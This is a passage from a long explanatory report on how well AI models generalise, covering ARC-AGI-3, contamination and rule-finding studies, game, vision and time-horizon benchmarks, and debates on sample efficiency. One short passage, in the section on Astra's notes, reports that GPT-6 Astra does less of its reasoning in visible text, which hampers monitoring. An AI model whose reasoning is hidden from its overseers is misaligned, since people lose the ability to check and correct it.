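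ARC Prize gives no counts for these errors. GPT-5.5 does not return its reasoning in the normal test, so the foundation relied on a separate mode that asks the model to describe what it is doing. Those descriptions come from different runs than the ones behind its official score. The harness may also have caused some of the errors, since GPT-5.6 Sol cleared cd82 once OpenAI let it retain its reasoning. When a model seemed unable to connect two observations, it may sometimes have lost the earlier one.

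### One harness, two games

Before the launch of ARC-AGI-3, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, ls20, ft09 and vc33. It then ran the harnesses on the whole public set, which the researchers had not seen. The Duke University harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of tr87 but left it at 0.0% on bp35. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that a harness's performance on games its builders have seen does not carry over to unseen ones.

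These two games are an imperfect test of that conclusion. According to the paper, the researchers worked from three other games, so tr87 should have been unfamiliar too. If so, the harness worked extremely well on one new game and not at all on another. Few people finish the game it failed on. The experiment shows that Opus 4.6 could play one of these games almost perfectly once somebody had supplied a way to approach it, but it is weaker evidence of a difference between known and unfamiliar games than the gap between 97.1% and 0.0% suggests.

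### Knowledge coverage and contamination

*ARC Prize 2025* offers a general explanation for such uneven performance. It says reasoning models can reliably automate a type of task if their training data covers the subject well enough and answers can be checked. The report cites the gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and a perfect score at that year's ICPC programming contest, both in subjects that meet these conditions. It says knowledge does not limit human reasoning in the same way.

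This explanation is weakened by the lack of an independent measure of coverage. When a model succeeds in a new area, one can always say afterwards that the training data must have covered it. The olympiad result fits the explanation, but it would also fit a model that reasons well about everything. Some ARC puzzles can also be solved without coverage. The same report describes CompressARC, a tiny network that starts from random settings and trains only on the puzzle it is solving, yet solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set.

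The report also warns of a new form of contamination (the presence of test tasks, or close relatives of them, in a model's training data). Hiding the test puzzles does not prevent this if models practise on very similar ones, as ARC Prize believes they did. As evidence, the report quotes the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. Models receive the puzzles as grids of digits, and ARC Prize's prompt neither mentions ARC nor explains which digit stands for which colour. Gemini still wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the pairings that ARC uses.

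This is good evidence that Gemini had trained on ARC material, which is unsurprising because the public puzzles have been online since 2019. It doesn't show how much the training helped, which the report says it can't measure.

*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a measurement. The researchers replaced the digits in the public evaluation puzzles with symbols, such as "!" for 0 and "?" for 1, which left the logic of every puzzle unchanged. They then gave each version to GPT-5.2 twice.

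| Test | Digits, two runs | Symbols, two runs |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 77.2%, 80.8% | 63.2%, 67.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 22.5%, 23.5% | 16.8%, 13.5% |

GPT-5.2 solved about 14 percentage points fewer ARC-AGI-1 puzzles when punctuation replaced the usual digits. Beger and colleagues take this as a sign that training on ARC tasks had fitted the model too closely to the usual format. They call the experiment preliminary, and it involved only one model. Even without contamination, models might read rows of punctuation less accurately than rows of digits, because tables of numbers appear in all kinds of text. GPT-5.2 still solved about two thirds of the puzzles with punctuation, so most of its ability on ARC-AGI-1 did not depend on the digits.

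### Seeing or reasoning

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, argue that ARC-style puzzles favour human eyesight. People see at a glance that a patch of cells is a square, but find the puzzles much harder when the grids are written as nested lists of digits. If models struggle to pick out the objects, a low score may indicate poor perception rather than poor reasoning.

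To separate the two, Wang and colleagues had a model describe each picture in a puzzle without seeing the others. Because the rule depends on comparing pictures, the descriptions could not give it away. A model then had to solve the puzzle with the descriptions added. The researchers used three sets of puzzles: Mini-ARC, which has small ARC-like grids; Bongard-LOGO, in which the solver decides which drawings share a concept; and ACRE, in which the solver works out which objects make a board light up.

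| Puzzles | Model | Pictures only | With its own descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC | GPT-4o | 8.05% | 20.13% |
| Bongard-LOGO | GPT-4o | 62% | 73% |
| ACRE | LLaVA-1.5 | 22% | 34.5% |

On ACRE, the weaker model, LLaVA-1.5, improved to 82.5% when given descriptions written by GPT-4o, not far below the 93% that GPT-4o achieved alone. Most of the difference between the two models on that task evidently came from visual perception.

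Wang and colleagues also read through the models' failures and attributed about 80% of them to perception. That figure depends on their rule of attributing each failure to the first step that went wrong, which hides any reasoning error that would have followed. In a sample of 50 Mini-ARC puzzles, for example, the descriptions reduced perception errors from 39 to 24, but reasoning errors rose from 5 to 13. About half of the failures no longer attributed to perception were therefore attributed to reasoning instead.

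Neither GPT-4o nor LLaVA-1.5 is a reasoning model, and the experiment didn't use the ARC-AGI tests themselves. But Beger and colleagues found a similar weakness when they tested newer models on ConceptARC, a set of simple grid puzzles grouped by concepts such as "inside and outside". OpenAI's o3 produced the right grid for 77.1% of the puzzles when it received them as text, but for only 5.6% when it received them as pictures. When it could also use programming tools to analyse the pictures, it produced the right grid for 29.2%. It stated the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles in that setting, so scoring only the final grids would have underestimated how many it understood.

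Poor visual perception is a less convincing explanation for low scores on the official ARC tests, where models usually receive the puzzles as text. Models still have to find objects in rows of digits, but Opus 4.6's success with the Duke harness shows that they sometimes can. Poor perception therefore explains a good part of the gap on picture puzzles, but it is unclear how much it explains elsewhere.

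### Right answers from unintended rules

Beger's team is part of computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute, which has studied these puzzles for several years. When *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) introduced the puzzles, people did far better than any machine. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, 2023) still found a large gap, and the version of GPT-4 that could process images did worse than the text-only version. By 2025, o3 scored 77.1% with text input, above the human score of 73%. The group then wanted to know whether a model that gives the right answer has found the rule the puzzle's designer intended.

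Beger and colleagues asked o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to state their rule along with each answer, and compared these rules with ones that people had written in an earlier study. In one puzzle, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects, which is the rule a human participant wrote. Gemini proposed sorting the shapes by size, then by the number that stands for their colour, and removing the first two. This fits the examples, but the numbers are arbitrary labels, and the rule gave the wrong answer on the test grid. In another puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle. Claude proposed listing the rarest values in order and taking the second smallest, which happened to give the right answer.

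About 27% of the correct answers from o3 and Gemini relied on an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 19% for Claude and 7% for people. People's rules also mentioned objects and shapes more often than the models' rules, which referred more to cells, rows and values.

The difference between models and people is less certain than these percentages suggest. Beger and colleagues could not classify about 19% of the rules that people gave with correct answers. In the extreme case that all of those were unintended, the human figure would be about 26%, almost the same as o3's. People also saw coloured pictures, so they had no numbers to sort by. The raters used their own judgement, though they agreed with one another about 85% of the time. A model may not have used the rule it stated, but its answer followed from that rule in over 90% of the cases the team examined.

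An unintended rule could still generalise well, even if no person would use it. OpenAI says that the intelligence produced by scaling deep learning isn't directly comparable to human intelligence. However, the unintended rules in this study seem unlikely to generalise well. Sorting by colour number, for example, stops working if somebody renumbers the colours, which makes the drop in GPT-5.2's scores after the switch to symbols more worrying.

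### Repeats with newer models

In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) tested whether a model that solves a puzzle can use the puzzle's rule in other ways. The model had to write a program that carries out the rule, judge whether five new examples follow it, invent an example, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an output grid to a possible input. They used 400 public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and five models: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, MiniMax M2.5 and Kimi K2.5.

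The models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic solved 84% to 89% of the puzzles in the ordinary way. But each of the five models passed all five tests on only 21% to 58% of the puzzles. On one puzzle, GPT-5.4 gave the correct grid and then failed all five tests. Models often contradicted their own program even when it was correct. On 50 new puzzles the team made by hand, the models passed all five tests on only 1% to 8%.

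Requiring a model to pass all five tests lowers its score even when it understands the puzzles well. A model that passed each test 90% of the time, with independent errors, would pass all five on only 59% of the puzzles. On the new puzzles, a 60% pass rate on each test would give a score of 8%. Beger and colleagues report this baseline. The study also has no human scores to compare with the models'. Two or three team members checked that the new puzzles were solvable by trying to produce the correct output grid for each, but that is only the ordinary task, and most people couldn't write the program. The contradictions are stronger evidence, because a person who can state a rule correctly would rarely reject an example that obeys it.

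The other study, *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026), used a generator to make 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. The best model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one grid for 93% of the puzzles, but all ten for only 23%. It scored 83% on puzzles about the centre of a grid, but only 40% on those about order and 36% on those about what is the same and what is different.

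A model that solves one grid out of ten may have a partial rule, or it may have the right rule and make mistakes in applying it. A model that always knew the rule but miscopied one grid in ten would complete all ten on only 35% of the puzzles. The study included only models with public parameters, so its results may not apply to the leading commercial ones.

Mondorf and colleagues also recorded Qwen's internal activity just after it had read the three examples of a puzzle, and checked whether puzzles that require the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, produced similar activity. In one of the later layers, two puzzles with the same operation produced more similar activity than two with different operations 73.4% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure was still 71.6% when the team compared only puzzles that looked alike. Models thus seem to represent something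 more general than the appearance of a grid, though the team has not shown that they use it to produce the answer.

The study also tested a small vision network called VARC, which the team trained only on these puzzles. After seeing three examples of each puzzle, VARC completed all ten test grids for 2% of the puzzles. With 24 examples, it did so for 58.3%, more than any of the language models managed with three. VARC isn't a reasoning model, but it illustrates how an inefficient learner can score well when given more examples.

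### Astra's notes

When GPT-6 Astra played the ARC-AGI-3 games, it wrote notes in its own shorthand. In s5i5, a game with coloured pieces that change length, one plan read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". The numbers 8 and 10 stand for colours, so the plan lists the pieces to adjust in order, with the new length for each step. Another note, "rotate=(49,18)", records where to click to turn a piece. In wa30, Astra used a single line to record the turn number and the player's position, and that the player was facing west and carrying nothing. ARC Prize had seen similar notes from other models but found Astra's unusually precise and dense.

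In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 worked out what two controls did but never formed a plan. Astra's notes contain the state of the game, the controls and a sequence of moves towards a goal. The notes may partly be a memory aid, since the Standard harness keeps nothing else.

The separate trial with programming tools gives better evidence that Astra had a working model of a game. In the maze game tu93, Astra wrote one program to find paths, then others to handle combat and moving patrols. It also wrote a program that compared its predictions with what happened on the screen. This comparison would catch an error like Opus 4.7's belief about teleporting, which went uncorrected because nothing in level 1 contradicted it.

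Gary Marcus, a psychologist and longstanding critic of AI hype, took the notes as support for his own position. In *On Progress Toward AGI*, a Physics Forums discussion, gleem quotes his first reaction. Marcus said Astra was by several accounts a genuine advance, and found it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product explicitly builds symbolic models of the world, which he had advocated for nearly a decade. gleem adds that Marcus needs to see more. Marcus describes the notes fairly, but a neural network wrote them as text, so they don't show whether designers need to build symbolic parts into a system.

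The notes also show only part of what Astra does. Kahn (2026) reports in *Fortune* that part of its architecture uses "recurrent depth", which passes information through the same layers repeatedly before the model produces any text. Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) says that Astra appears to do less of its thinking out loud. In the harness that gave the 99.9% score, even ARC Prize cannot see the retained reasoning. Researchers who repeated the replay analysis with Astra would therefore have less text to examine.

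### Which findings still stand

Astra's 99.9% score shows that the errors in the replays are no longer a general limit on AI models. A model that regularly mistook new games for Tetris, or carried a false theory from one level to the next, could not have cleared nearly every level of 55 hidden games. The difficulty of finding objects in a large grid did not stop Astra either. In its post on the result, ARC Prize describes Astra's successes but does not say whether the old errors caused it to lose points in the Standard harness.

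The strong form of the claim that knowledge coverage limits reasoning is harder to defend, because the hidden games use mechanics that the public ones mostly lack. It could still be true if Astra had practised on many similar games, but outsiders can't inspect its training data to check.

The studies of intended rules, symbols in place of digits, and multiple uses of one rule did not include Astra, and apparently nobody has repeated them with it. Their findings have therefore been shown only for the models tested, the newest of which are from the generation of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. It is also unknown how robust Astra's shorthand is. The ARC-AGI-3 games follow fixed rules, so a description that is correct on one turn stays correct on the next. A game that changed a rule halfway through a level would show whether Astra detects that its notes have become wrong.

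## Other tests and real work

The ARC-AGI tests all come from one foundation and use coloured grids. If GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 reflects a general ability to learn new tasks, strong models should also do well on unfamiliar tasks from other designers. In 2026, strong models caught up with ordinary players in simple video games but remained far behind people on questions about everyday photographs and video clips. Performance on longer work is harder to judge because many of the results have no human score for comparison.

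### Unfamiliar video games

People have invented games that exercise almost every human skill. In *AI GameStore*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) therefore propose measuring general intelligence by how well a machine learns to play any game people might enjoy, compared with people who have had the same amount of play. As a first step, they had a language model rebuild 100 popular games from Apple's App Store and Steam as short browser games, then played each one and told the model what to fix. They recruited 106 people online to play ten of the games each, for two minutes per game. Seven models also played, with the game paused after each second of play to give them time to compute their next moves. The models took 12 to 18 times as long as people.

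The best model reached 8.5% of the human level. Ying and colleagues set the median human score in each game to 100, counted any model score below 1 as 1, and took the geometric mean of each model's scores (the nth root of the product of n scores). Very low scores pull a geometric mean down sharply. A model that scored 1 on 35 games and 27 on the other 65 would have a geometric mean of 8.5. The real results were similar. Models made almost no progress on 30% to 40% of the games and scored between 10 and 30 on most of the rest.

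Eight months later, Han, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *VISTA*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol on the ten public games. VISTA is a harness for models that can process images. It saves every frame, and the model can call up any earlier one, enlarge part of it or read the exact colour of a pixel. In three runs, Sol scored 120, 149 and 140, so by this measure it was ahead of the median player.

That is a very large improvement, but it was measured on ten games instead of a hundred. Han and colleagues can't rule out that the games were in Sol's training data, since they were public before the model came out. The geometric mean can also overstate how well a model does across the games. A model that scored only 60 on nine games but 100 times the human median on the tenth would average 100.

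Results were similar on a second set of games, GameWorld, which has 170 tasks in 34 browser games. Sol with VISTA completed 63.3% of the tasks, averaged over three runs. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) lists 55.3% for a human novice and 77.1% for an expert who had studied the rules and practised the controls beforehand. Each human figure comes from a single computer science graduate student, so they are weak evidence about people in general.

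Han and colleagues also redrew the public ARC-AGI-3 games in three dimensions. Sol with VISTA could still play most of them, but its score fell from 99.0 to 84.1 and its moves more than doubled, from 9,126 to 20,640. Nobody has reported how people do on the redrawn versions, so some of the decline may be because those versions are harder for people too.

Practice on some games helps models with others. *Game2Player* (2026) describes small open models trained on a large collection of gameplay. On GameWorld, which shares no games with that collection, they scored more than 20 percentage points higher than the same models without that training. This is generalisation in the ordinary sense, but it doesn't settle whether a model needs more practice than a person, because the human novice had presumably played other games too.

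### Everyday scenes

Most people can tell from a photograph whether a car would fit between two parked ones. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) collects 522 questions of this kind about pictures and short videos, none of which needs specialist knowledge. One video shows somebody running after a bus and then stopping, and the question is why. Another item shows a row of beakers with one label hidden, and the solver can work it out because the visible labels go up in equal steps.

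Twenty people answered 93.1% of the questions correctly. Astra came first among the 25 models tested, with 53.6% at its highest reasoning effort. Its weakest area was social understanding, where it scored 46.1% and people scored 89.1%. Without the pictures, Astra scored 6.6%, so guessing from the wording explains very little of its score. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 30.0%, so a single generation of OpenAI's models closed more than a third of the gap with people.

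The human score of 93.1% is high partly because of how Guo and colleagues chose the questions. Annotators wrote 3,466 questions, and the team kept only those on which the reviewers agreed unanimously. The score therefore doesn't measure how often people agree about what is happening in scenes in general. Guo and colleagues add that the questions about emotions and intentions measure agreement with their annotators, who may share a narrow background.

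They also sorted 8,573 wrong answers by cause. About 53% came from misreading something visible, such as which way a person was facing, 41% from failing to infer something the picture didn't show, and only 5% from faulty logic. More thinking did not reliably help. On questions about what had happened before the picture was taken, Astra's accuracy was 14 points lower at the effort setting just above "high" than at "high".

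Better tools helped more. On a subset of 388 tasks, Claude Opus 5's score rose from 30.8% to 51.3% when it worked inside Claude Code, Anthropic's software for running its models as agents. Astra reached 59.3% in Codex, OpenAI's equivalent. A second look let the models find cues they had missed, but they made depth errors about as often as before, treating objects that overlap in a picture as if they lined up in space.

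*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested simpler skills, such as counting objects, following a line through a tangle or working out how many eggs three trays can hold. It included only questions that three people had all answered correctly, 2,876 in total. Astra again did best, with 65.6%, although a model got credit for a question if any one of three tries was right. On counting, Astra scored 27.5%, up from 10.7% for Sol.

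These figures overstate how badly models see. Su and colleagues checked that people could answer the questions, then removed those that models had already mastered. The score therefore shows that the best models still get many easy questions wrong, but not how often a model would err on a random sample of everyday visual tasks.

*BabyVision* (2026), another test of basic vision, attributes models' errors to the way they handle shapes. People compare two shapes directly, whereas a model tends to turn them into something like a verbal description, which loses the exact curve or edge that matters. Han and colleagues tried VISTA on 39 BabyVision questions, all mazes or tangled lines. Being able to zoom in raised Sol's score from 41.0% to 63.2%. The adults who had taken the test scored 92.3% on those two types of question.

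| Test | People | Model | Model's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI GameStore, ten public games | Median set to 100 | GPT-5.6 Sol with VISTA | 120, 149 and 140 |
| GameWorld | 55.3% (novice), 77.1% (expert) | GPT-5.6 Sol with VISTA | 63.3% |
| BabyVision, mazes and lines | 92.3% | GPT-5.6 Sol with VISTA | 63.2% |
| Humanity's Sixth Sense | 93.1% | GPT-6 Astra | 53.6% |
| HumanSightBench | All three checkers right on every item | GPT-6 Astra | 65.6%, best of three tries |

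The first three rows are the most useful because the model and harness stay the same. With VISTA, Sol clears every public ARC-AGI-3 game and beats the typical player at casual games, but gets more than a third of the mazes and tangled lines wrong. Its skill at working out rules carries over to other games but doesn't make up for its weak visual perception.

Whether a model's poor eyesight counts as weak generalisation depends on the definition. By the test-maker's criterion the gap remains, since Guo's and Su's teams built new tasks in late 2026 that ordinary people solve but the best models often fail. But following a line across a page involves hardly any learning, and nobody would conclude that a person who failed at it because of blurred vision was slow to learn.

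Designers of image-generation tests can make up the rules, which may make these tests cleaner. *GENIUS* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave models 510 tasks, such as drawing a scene in which an object's weight depends on its colour. The best model, Google's Nano Banana Pro, scored 57.19 out of 100. On tasks whose rules contradict common sense, it earned about 91% of the marks for looks but only 53% for following the rule. An and colleagues say that people adapt to such rules effortlessly, but their main results include no human score, and most people couldn't draw the pictures. The results are from February, so they show a weakness in the models of that time but don't establish a current gap.

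### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, rates models on longer work by how long the same work takes people. It records how long skilled people need for each task in a large suite, mostly in software and research engineering, and then has models attempt the tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts. A model with a 12-hour horizon may finish a 12-hour task in far less time.

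METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. It has the form

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{b}}$$

where $p(t)$ is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time $t$, $h$ is the 50% horizon, and $b$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the chance is one half. For an 80% chance, $(t/h)^b$ has to equal 1/4, so the 80% horizon is $h/4^{1/b}$. If $b$ were 2, it would be half as long as the 50% horizon.

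Real curves are much flatter. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which reproduces METR's data, lists a 50% horizon of about 12.0 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, so $b$ is about 0.6. By the same curve, the model would complete 40% of tasks that take a person 24 hours, but fail one in five that take 70 minutes. It would reach a 99% success rate only on tasks that take a person about 20 seconds. That last figure is unreliable because it lies so far from the middle of the curve, but it shows why a long horizon doesn't make a model safe to leave unsupervised.

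One possible explanation is that a model has the same small chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of work. If so, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) puts the ratio at roughly a quarter, citing an analysis by Toby Ord. For Opus 4.6 the ratio is about a tenth, which suggests that task length is a poor guide to what the model can do. It must find some short tasks hard for other reasons. However, the estimates are rough, and METR's range for the model's 50% horizon runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours.

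Progress can also look faster on one horizon than on the other. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, released three months apart, the 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.4, from about 4.9 to 12.0 hours, while the 80% horizon grew by a factor of only 1.4, from 49 to 70 minutes.

In January, using an enlarged task suite, METR (2026) estimated that time horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023. Within months, the strongest models had also exceeded the range that the new suite could measure reliably. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* treats measurements above 16 hours as unreliable.

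METR responded in November with longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented them in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and in the rest of the title they describe these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays the main result from a report in The Information. Astra and other recent models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length is doubling about every 3.6 months.

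The commentator Ramez Naam doubts that such figures describe real jobs. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he says that data from inside OpenAI and Google show far shorter horizons on the work their staff do. At OpenAI, he says, the 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. He argues that the gap arises because test designers need tasks that a program can mark, and those tasks are tidier than most work. If he is right, METR's original suite mostly tested models on the kind of task that developers find easiest to train them on.

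### Office work on a computer

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests whether a model can do office work by operating a desktop computer. Its 108 tasks take a person a median of about 1.6 hours, according to *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026). When the test came out in June, the best model fully completed 20.6% of the tasks. Scores were lower on longer tasks. GPT-5.5 completed 6 of the 25 tasks annotators expected to take a person less than 45 minutes, and none of the 17 they expected to take longest.

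In September, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model, reported a score of 72.6%. This is not directly comparable with the 20.6%, which counts only tasks in which the model passed every checkpoint. OpenAI reported partial scores, which give credit for each checkpoint passed, so an agent that fills in nine tenths of a form correctly earns most of the marks instead of none. OpenAI also used a later version of the test and only the tasks that work without internet access.

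A model's partial-credit score can be much higher than its completion rate, even on the same tasks. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen-CUA-Max earned 53.3% in partial credit but fully completed only 21.2% of the tasks. We therefore can't infer from Astra's partial score how many tasks it finished. By OpenAI's own figures, Astra had a modest lead over Claude Opus 5 (70.2%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (65.7%), though it took only about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for Sol.

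### Research with no answer key

Unlike office tasks, research often has no known right answer. In July, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing for each question, and the papers' own authors graded the results. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents could not have seen the answers in training.

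The agents did all the engineering without human help, but they made little progress on the research questions, and the original authors rejected both results. Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew which approach had worked in their own research, which may have made them less open to a different one. Nobody gave an outside researcher the same six days, so the study can't show how far the agents fell short of what a person would have done.

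METR found a similar weakness in its November update. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of coverage in MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This second task is more useful for comparing models with humans, because people did it too.

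The contrast is even sharper in mathematics. Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely difficult problems with known answers. In the official run of FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 open problems, it solved 2 (3%). No mathematician had solved any of the 68, so the result is some evidence of how far Astra can go beyond existing knowledge, but it doesn't measure any gap between Astra and people.

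### Two indices, two verdicts

Some organisations combine many tests into one number. Astra ranked first on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. On the version of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index current at its launch, Astra scored 61.2 and its predecessor, Sol, scored 60.9. OpenAI included both scores in its announcement, along with higher ones for three Anthropic models.

The split is possible because Astra improved greatly on some tests and got worse on others. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra dropped in Artificial Analysis's rankings on a test of workplace tasks from 44 occupations. It also did worse than Sol at customer service, scientific programming and reasoning across long documents. On a different test of long texts, which OpenAI ran, Astra scored 96.3% at the greatest length, up from Sol's 73.8%. An index can rise, fall or stay level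 depending on which of these tests it includes and how it weights them.

A record score on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't by itself predict that a model will do better work overall. Claude Opus 5 scored less than half as much as Astra on the games with the same harness, but it scored higher than Astra on the Artificial Analysis index, at 63.1. Much of that index may test knowledge and practice more than quick learning, which could explain the difference.

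### Experience in one job

None of these tests measures whether an agent gets better at a job over several weeks. Ying and colleagues gave each person a single two-minute turn at a game, and Kirgis and colleagues stopped after six days. Human employees are usually least useful in their first week, so short tests leave out the period when people improve most.

The nearest evidence comes from tests that give models longer to work. Margondai and colleagues cite RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks. Given two hours each, the best agents scored about four times as high as human experts, but given 32 hours, the experts scored twice as high as the agents. The experts evidently made better use of the extra time, perhaps because they learned from what they had already tried. Margondai and colleagues also describe Vending-Bench, a simulation of running a simple business over a long period.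 Every model had some runs in which it got stuck in a loop of mistakes and never recovered, and running out of room to store past events did not seem to be the cause. Both results date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may do better.

Developers now let agents take notes that outlast a single session. In the Codex software, Astra can keep notes and search its earlier work when its context fills up. Han and colleagues measured what note-taking alone added in the ARC-AGI-3 games. When they gave Sol two files for its notes and encouraged it to build a model of the game, its score rose from 65.8 to 70.1. That is a small gain over a few hours of play, and it may be a poor guide to a job in which useful lessons accumulate over months.

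### Why failures at work are hard to interpret

An agent can fail at work for reasons that have nothing to do with learning. Suppose a manager asks for the quarterly report, and the agent produces a competent one in the wrong format. Everyone in the office knows the finance director only reads the one-page version, but nobody has written this down. A new employee would make the same mistake on her first day. Test designers try to remove such problems by writing full instructions, which makes it less surprising that models do better on tests than in companies.

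A model can also seem to lack ability because it lacks the right tools. Anyone who tested Opus 5 on *Humanity's Sixth Sense* only without Claude Code would have blamed the model for all of its errors.

Small slips also add up over a long task. Qwen-CUA-Max took an average of 207 steps on each OSWorld 2.0 task. If an agent had a 1 in 200 chance at each step of making an error it could not undo, it would finish only about 35% of tasks of that length, even if it understood every task perfectly. An agent that generalises excellently could therefore still have a low completion rate because its reliability is mediocre. To tell whether poor generalisation or poor reliability is the cause, we would need to know whether the agent fails at random or keeps failing at the same unfamiliar step.

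Success is just as ambiguous. OpenAI says that it combined Astra's computer skills with "targeted training for professional environments", so some of Astra's success at office work may be what Chollet calls bought skill, which comes from training rather than from an ability to generalise.

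## Theories of learning and what they predict

A model can reach the same test score through heavy training on similar tasks or through a general ability to learn, but heavy training won't help much on the next unfamiliar test. Theories of how models learn therefore make different predictions about whether people will keep generalising better than models.

### Good scores, poor generalisation

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" (*Ilya Sutskever*). They were discussing why models did so well on hard tests but had so little economic effect. Sutskever gave the example of a programmer who asks a model to fix a bug. The model fixes it but introduces a second bug, and when the programmer points that one out, the model brings back the first.

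Sutskever's explanation is that developers want good scores at launch, so they take inspiration from published tests when they choose practice tasks for reinforcement learning. If what a model learns from those tasks carries over poorly to others, its test scores will be much better than its ordinary work. Sutskever compares such a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Another student practises for 100 hours and also does well. Sutskever and Patel both expect the second student to have the better career.

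The argument depends on the claim about poor carry-over, since practising for a test does no harm if it improves everything else too. One reply is that agents often fail at ordinary work for other reasons, such as missing tools or unwritten office rules. Another is that Sutskever was describing the models of 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2, the highest score ARC Prize (2025) had verified for a commercial model by the end of that year's competition. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol has since passed 90%.

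However, Sutskever's explanation predicts that scores on published tests will rise, so such a rise can't refute it. GPT-6 Astra scored much higher than Sol on ARC-AGI-3 but barely higher on the Artificial Analysis index, which gives his explanation some support.

Sutskever doesn't think the gap is permanent. He takes people as proof that a better learning method exists, and says he has ideas about it that he can't discuss. He doubts that scale alone will be enough. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he expects another hundredfold increase in scale to make a difference without transforming what models can do. He worries that human neurons may do more computation than researchers think, which could be an obstacle.

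### Sample efficiency

A learner is more sample-efficient the fewer examples it needs to reach a given level of skill. According to Margondai and colleagues, children encounter fewer than 100 million words by the age of thirteen, while language models train on 1,000 to 10,000 times as many. That is roughly 100 billion to a trillion words. At a child's pace of about 21,000 words a day, it would take between 13,000 and 130,000 years to encounter that many. The researchers' range comes from papers published in 2023 and 2025, and it may be too low for the newest models.

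People who argue from these figures that the gap will last make two further assumptions. The first is that a learner who needs thousands of times more text gets less of general use from each sentence. The second is that the same weakness will appear whenever the model has to learn something new.

Defenders of the models can reply that word counts leave out the child's head start, since evolution has shaped the human brain for hundreds of millions of years. Sutskever accepts this for sight, hearing and movement, which our ancestors needed. He rejects it for mathematics and programming because they are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them. People learn these subjects from little data, so he concludes that they have a better learning method than the models. That doesn't quite follow, because an ability that evolved for planning a hunt or understanding a conversation might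 also help with programming.

The word count also leaves out what children see and touch. A thirteen-year-old who has been awake for 14 hours a day has had about 66,000 hours of such experience. Sutskever doubts that this makes up the difference, because young children spend most of their time at home and see little variety. He recalls that at five he could recognise cars well enough to drive, though he admits that evolution may explain this too.

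Sutskever suspects that people learn quickly partly because they can judge their own progress. A teenager learning to drive notices at once when she is driving badly. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, a model learns nothing until it has finished the task and received a grade, which may take thousands of steps. A value function, which estimates how well the task is going, would give it feedback sooner. A chess player who loses a piece, for example, knows before the game ends that she made a mistake. But Sutskever thinks a model could learn the same things without a value function, only more slowly, so he doesn't regard it as the fundamental difference between people and models.

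The 2026 results mainly undermine the premise that a model trained slowly will also learn slowly afterwards. A model can learn a rule from its prompt without changing its parameters, and this kind of learning can be fast even if the training that made it possible was slow. Evolution was also slow, yet it produced people, who can learn quickly. Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on nearly every level of ARC-AGI-3, which shows that it is efficient within a game. But it was trained on far more text than any human player has read, so the result doesn't settle whether the whole process, including training, is efficient.

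The sample-efficiency argument remains strong for tasks that require more experience than fits in a prompt, because the developer must then train the model instead. Researchers have tried to train language models on as little text as a child gets, but Margondai and colleagues report that even models built for this rarely match those trained on large amounts of data.

### Coverage

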